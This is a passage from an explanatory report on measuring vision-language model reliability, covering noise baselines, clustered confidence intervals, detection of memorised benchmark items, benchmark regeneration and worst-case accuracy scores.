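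A very noisy model can therefore appear less sensitive to wording than it is. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that one model seemed less sensitive when run inside an agent program than when queried directly, because its agreement with itself across repeats had fallen faster than its agreement between wordings. They don't interpret a result if the model agrees with itself on fewer than 90 per cent of repeats. The model in the worked example, at 95 per cent, would pass this test.

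Romanou and colleagues ran each input only once, and they acknowledge that their figure for the effect of wording is an upper limit that includes random noise. Faghih and colleagues reduced the noise by always taking the model's most probable word, but then the test no longer matches how most people use these models.

Noise matters even more when a study counts questions instead of pairs. If 5 per cent of pairs disagree and the flips are independent, the share of questions with at least one flip over four paraphrases is:

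1 − 0.95⁴ = 0.185, or about 19 per cent

The same calculation applies when the wording does not change. A model whose answers vary at random in 5 per cent of comparisons would appear to flip on about 19 per cent of questions after four identical repeats. A per-question flip rate therefore needs a noise baseline that is also measured per question, with the same number of repeats.

A test of one particular kind of change needs ordinary paraphrasing as a second baseline, alongside random noise. Any rewording of a question may change some of a model's answers, so a dialect, for example, has a specific effect only if it changes more answers than an ordinary paraphrase does. *Compared to What?* (2026) applied both baselines to altered medical prompts and found that some alterations had effects larger than random noise but no larger than ordinary paraphrasing.

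### Confidence intervals and the size of the test

The example has 1,000 answers, but they don't provide as much information as answers to 1,000 different questions. If a model gets one wording right, it will probably get the others right too. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains that the usual formula assumes independent answers and gives the wrong margin of error when questions come in related groups. The remedy is to calculate one score per question and measure how much those scores vary. With x_i as the score for question i, x̄ as the average and N as the number of questions:

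standard error = √[ Σ(x_i − x̄)² / (N(N − 1)) ]

The table shows the 95 per cent margins for the example, calculated both ways.

| Measure | Treating answers or pairs as independent | Treating the question as the unit |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy, 78% | ± 2.6 points | ± 4.4 points |
| Disagreeing pairs, 18% | ± 1.7 points | ± 3.8 points |

The error is larger for pairs because each question contributes ten of them, and each answer appears in four. Treating the pairs as independent would make the interval less than half as wide as it should be, so small differences between models could wrongly appear significant.

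*GYROval* (2026) cites a standard formula for this loss of information, the design effect, 1 + ρ(n − 1), where n is the number of answers per question and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same question. In the example, n is 5 and ρ is about 0.48, so the design effect for accuracy is 1 + 0.48 × 4, or about 2.9. The 1,000 answers therefore give about as much information as 345 independent ones.

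Adding questions to a test improves the precision of its accuracy estimate more than adding wordings does. Going from five wordings per question to ten would narrow the margin of error only from 4.4 to about 4.2 points. Using the same 1,000 extra answers for another 200 questions, with five wordings each, would narrow it to 3.1 points.

When a measure has no simple formula for its confidence interval, the tester can use a bootstrap. Software draws 200 questions at random from the 200, allowing repeats and keeping each question's wordings together, then recalculates the measure. The spread of the results over thousands of draws gives the interval. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, draws whole groups in this way. A comparison of two conditions, such as two marker styles, should use the same drawn questions for both, as Feng and colleagues did.

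If several questions share one picture, the picture should be the unit of analysis, because a model that misreads it can get all of those questions wrong. Standard errors that account for this grouping can be three times as large as those that don't, according to the release notes of *lmms-eval*, EvolvingLMMs-Lab's widely used toolkit for testing multimodal models.

*GYROval* gives about 50 groups as the usual minimum for this kind of correction, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against the usual normal approximation for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. A test of 200 questions is near that limit, and splitting it among seven types of variation puts each type well below it, so each type needs enough questions of its own. Testing many types also produces some significant results by chance. The tester should therefore correct for the number of comparisons, for example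 with the Holm method in *evalci*.

The unit of analysis for claims about models in general is the company, because models from the same company often share training data and methods and so are not independent pieces of evidence. When Bellibatlu and colleagues grouped their 25 models by company, two of their four main claims no longer held.

### Memorised test items

Public benchmarks can end up in a model's training data. A model that has memorised a question and its answer may answer correctly without using the picture properly, which inflates its score.

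Rewording the questions is a simple check for memorisation. A model that has memorised the original text should do better on the original questions than on paraphrases. But Faghih and colleagues warn that ordinary sensitivity to wording can produce the same gap. The models they tested often got the original right and a paraphrase wrong, but the reverse was also common, which memorisation can't explain.

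A tester should count how many answers change in each direction when the questions are paraphrased. Thirty changes from right to wrong and 28 from wrong to right suggest general instability. Fifty and eight could mean that the model memorised the original questions, although those questions might just be clearer than the paraphrases. A model trained before the benchmark came out is a useful comparison, because it can't have memorised the questions.

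A model could also pass the paraphrase check because it trained on reworded copies of the test. Park, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, change the picture instead. They pick a different answer option at random, have GPT-4o describe a version of the picture in which that option is right, and generate that version with an image model that keeps the original outlines. For example, a speed-limit sign might change from 35 to 45. A model that uses the picture should change its answer, while one that has memorised the question should repeat the original answer.

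To test the method, they deliberately trained two VLMs on the questions and answers of existing benchmarks. The table shows percentage accuracy on MMStar, a multiple-choice benchmark whose questions cannot be answered without the picture.

| Model | Original pictures | Changed pictures |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 37.8 | 69.3 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B, trained on the test three times | 54.3 | 38.2 |
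| Qwen2-VL-7B | 62.0 | 78.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, trained on the test three times | 99.0 | 56.0 |

The ordinary models did better on the changed pictures, which tend to show the relevant detail more clearly, and the contaminated ones did much worse. Rotating the answer options, as in MMBench's CircularEval, was less informative because it lowered the scores of the ordinary and contaminated Qwen2-VL by similar amounts, 6.1 and 6.3 points respectively.

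The method also works when the training questions were paraphrases. With one of the two training methods, LLaVA models trained three times on reworded MMStar questions scored 62.2 per cent on the original pictures and 40.8 per cent on the changed ones. The method doesn't need generated pictures either. When Park and colleagues trained LLaVA on one photograph from each *NaturalBench* pair, its accuracy rose to 98.6 per cent on those photographs but was 53.1 per cent on the others, close to guessing.

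Mild contamination is harder to detect. Park and colleagues flag a model if it does worse on the changed pictures than on the originals. But an uncontaminated LLaVA gains 31.5 points on the changed MMStar pictures, so memorisation could cut that gain by 30 points and still go unnoticed. One LLaVA version, after a single pass through reworded MMStar questions, fell by only 1.2 points, or about six questions. A model trained on test questions mixed into a much larger training set fell by 1.8 points, or eight questions out of 440. Both models were flagged correctly, but drops this small are weak evidence.

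Many generated pictures also have to be discarded. After people removed those without a clear answer, only 440 of 765 remained for one benchmark and 495 of 1,500 for MMStar. Park and colleagues tried OpenAI's o3 as an automatic filter for the first set. It kept 294 pictures, including 253 of the 440 that people had kept. o3 and the people made the same decision on only 70 per cent of the 765 pictures, though Park and colleagues describe the agreement as high.

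Another option is to keep the picture and change the task. *Reasoning Multimodal Large Language Model* (2025) argues that a contaminated model may still recognise a slightly altered question, so the paper also tests whether the model can describe the same picture or write a relevant question about it. A high score on the original task and low scores on the others suggest memorisation, though some models may just be poor at describing pictures.

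### Regenerating the benchmark

Testers can limit memorisation by replacing the questions regularly, since a model can't have memorised a question written after its training ended. *KBE-DME* (2025) generates new questions from existing multimodal benchmarks and can vary their difficulty, which also helps when models approach the maximum score. The *NaturalBench* method needs only captioned photographs, and the researchers have applied it to new collections, including ones with Chinese and Hindi captions.

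New questions about old pictures protect less against training-data contamination than new photographs do, because a model may have trained on the old pictures and their captions. New photographs cost more, however, and people have to check the new items in either case.

Regeneration also makes it harder to measure progress. If a model scores 70 per cent on one edition and its successor scores 75 per cent on the next, the second edition may just have been easier. Testers can avoid this problem by running both models on the same edition. They can also keep a fixed set of questions private and include it in every edition, so that a change in difficulty shows up as a gap between scores on the private and new questions.

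### Unlikely wordings and worst-case scores

Worst-case accuracy gives the same weight to a wording that one user in a thousand would choose as to the most common one. In the worked example, if the two wordings that fail on each of the 60 unstable questions made up only 5 per cent of what users write, users would get a right answer 88.5 per cent of the time (60 + 30 × 0.95), far above the worst-case score of 60 per cent. Mean accuracy, at 78 per cent, is also too low, because it treats all five wordings as equally common.

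Worst-case accuracy, which counts an item as correct only if the model gets every wording right, depends on how many wordings the tester tries. If a model has an independent 95 per cent chance of getting each wording right, its worst-case accuracy is 77 per cent with five wordings and 36 per cent with twenty. Random variation in the model's answers lowers the score in the same way. Worst-case scores are therefore comparable only between models tested on the same items with the same number of wordings and repeats.

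Worst-case accuracy is still worth reporting, though these are good reasons not to make it the main score. A wording that is rare overall may be normal for one group. If a model fails on questions in African American English, an average weighted by all users could hide the problem almost completely, even though some people would run into it every day. Separate scores for each group would show this more directly than a single worst-case figure, provided the test includes that group's wordings.

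Inconsistent answers to unusual wordings of a question can also signal that a VLM's answer to the ordinary wording is wrong. In *Consistency and Uncertainty*, Khan and Fu (2024) had a small model write up to five alternative questions from a picture and a VLM's first answer. Many weren't valid paraphrases, but the more often the VLM repeated its first answer, the more likely that answer was to be right. The link was weakest for questions that people had written to fool models, and the VLMs tested were much older than current ones. Such loose rewordings would be useless for measuring a flip rate, but they could help an app decide when to ask the user to check an answer.

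How much weight to give the worst case depends on how much harm an error could do. Someone sorting holiday photographs can try another wording if the first one fails, so average accuracy over common wordings is a sensible main score. A doctor who asks about an X-ray once cannot know whether another wording would have produced the opposite answer. For that use, a buyer could require a minimum worst-case accuracy over a fixed list of wordings that doctors have confirmed they would use.
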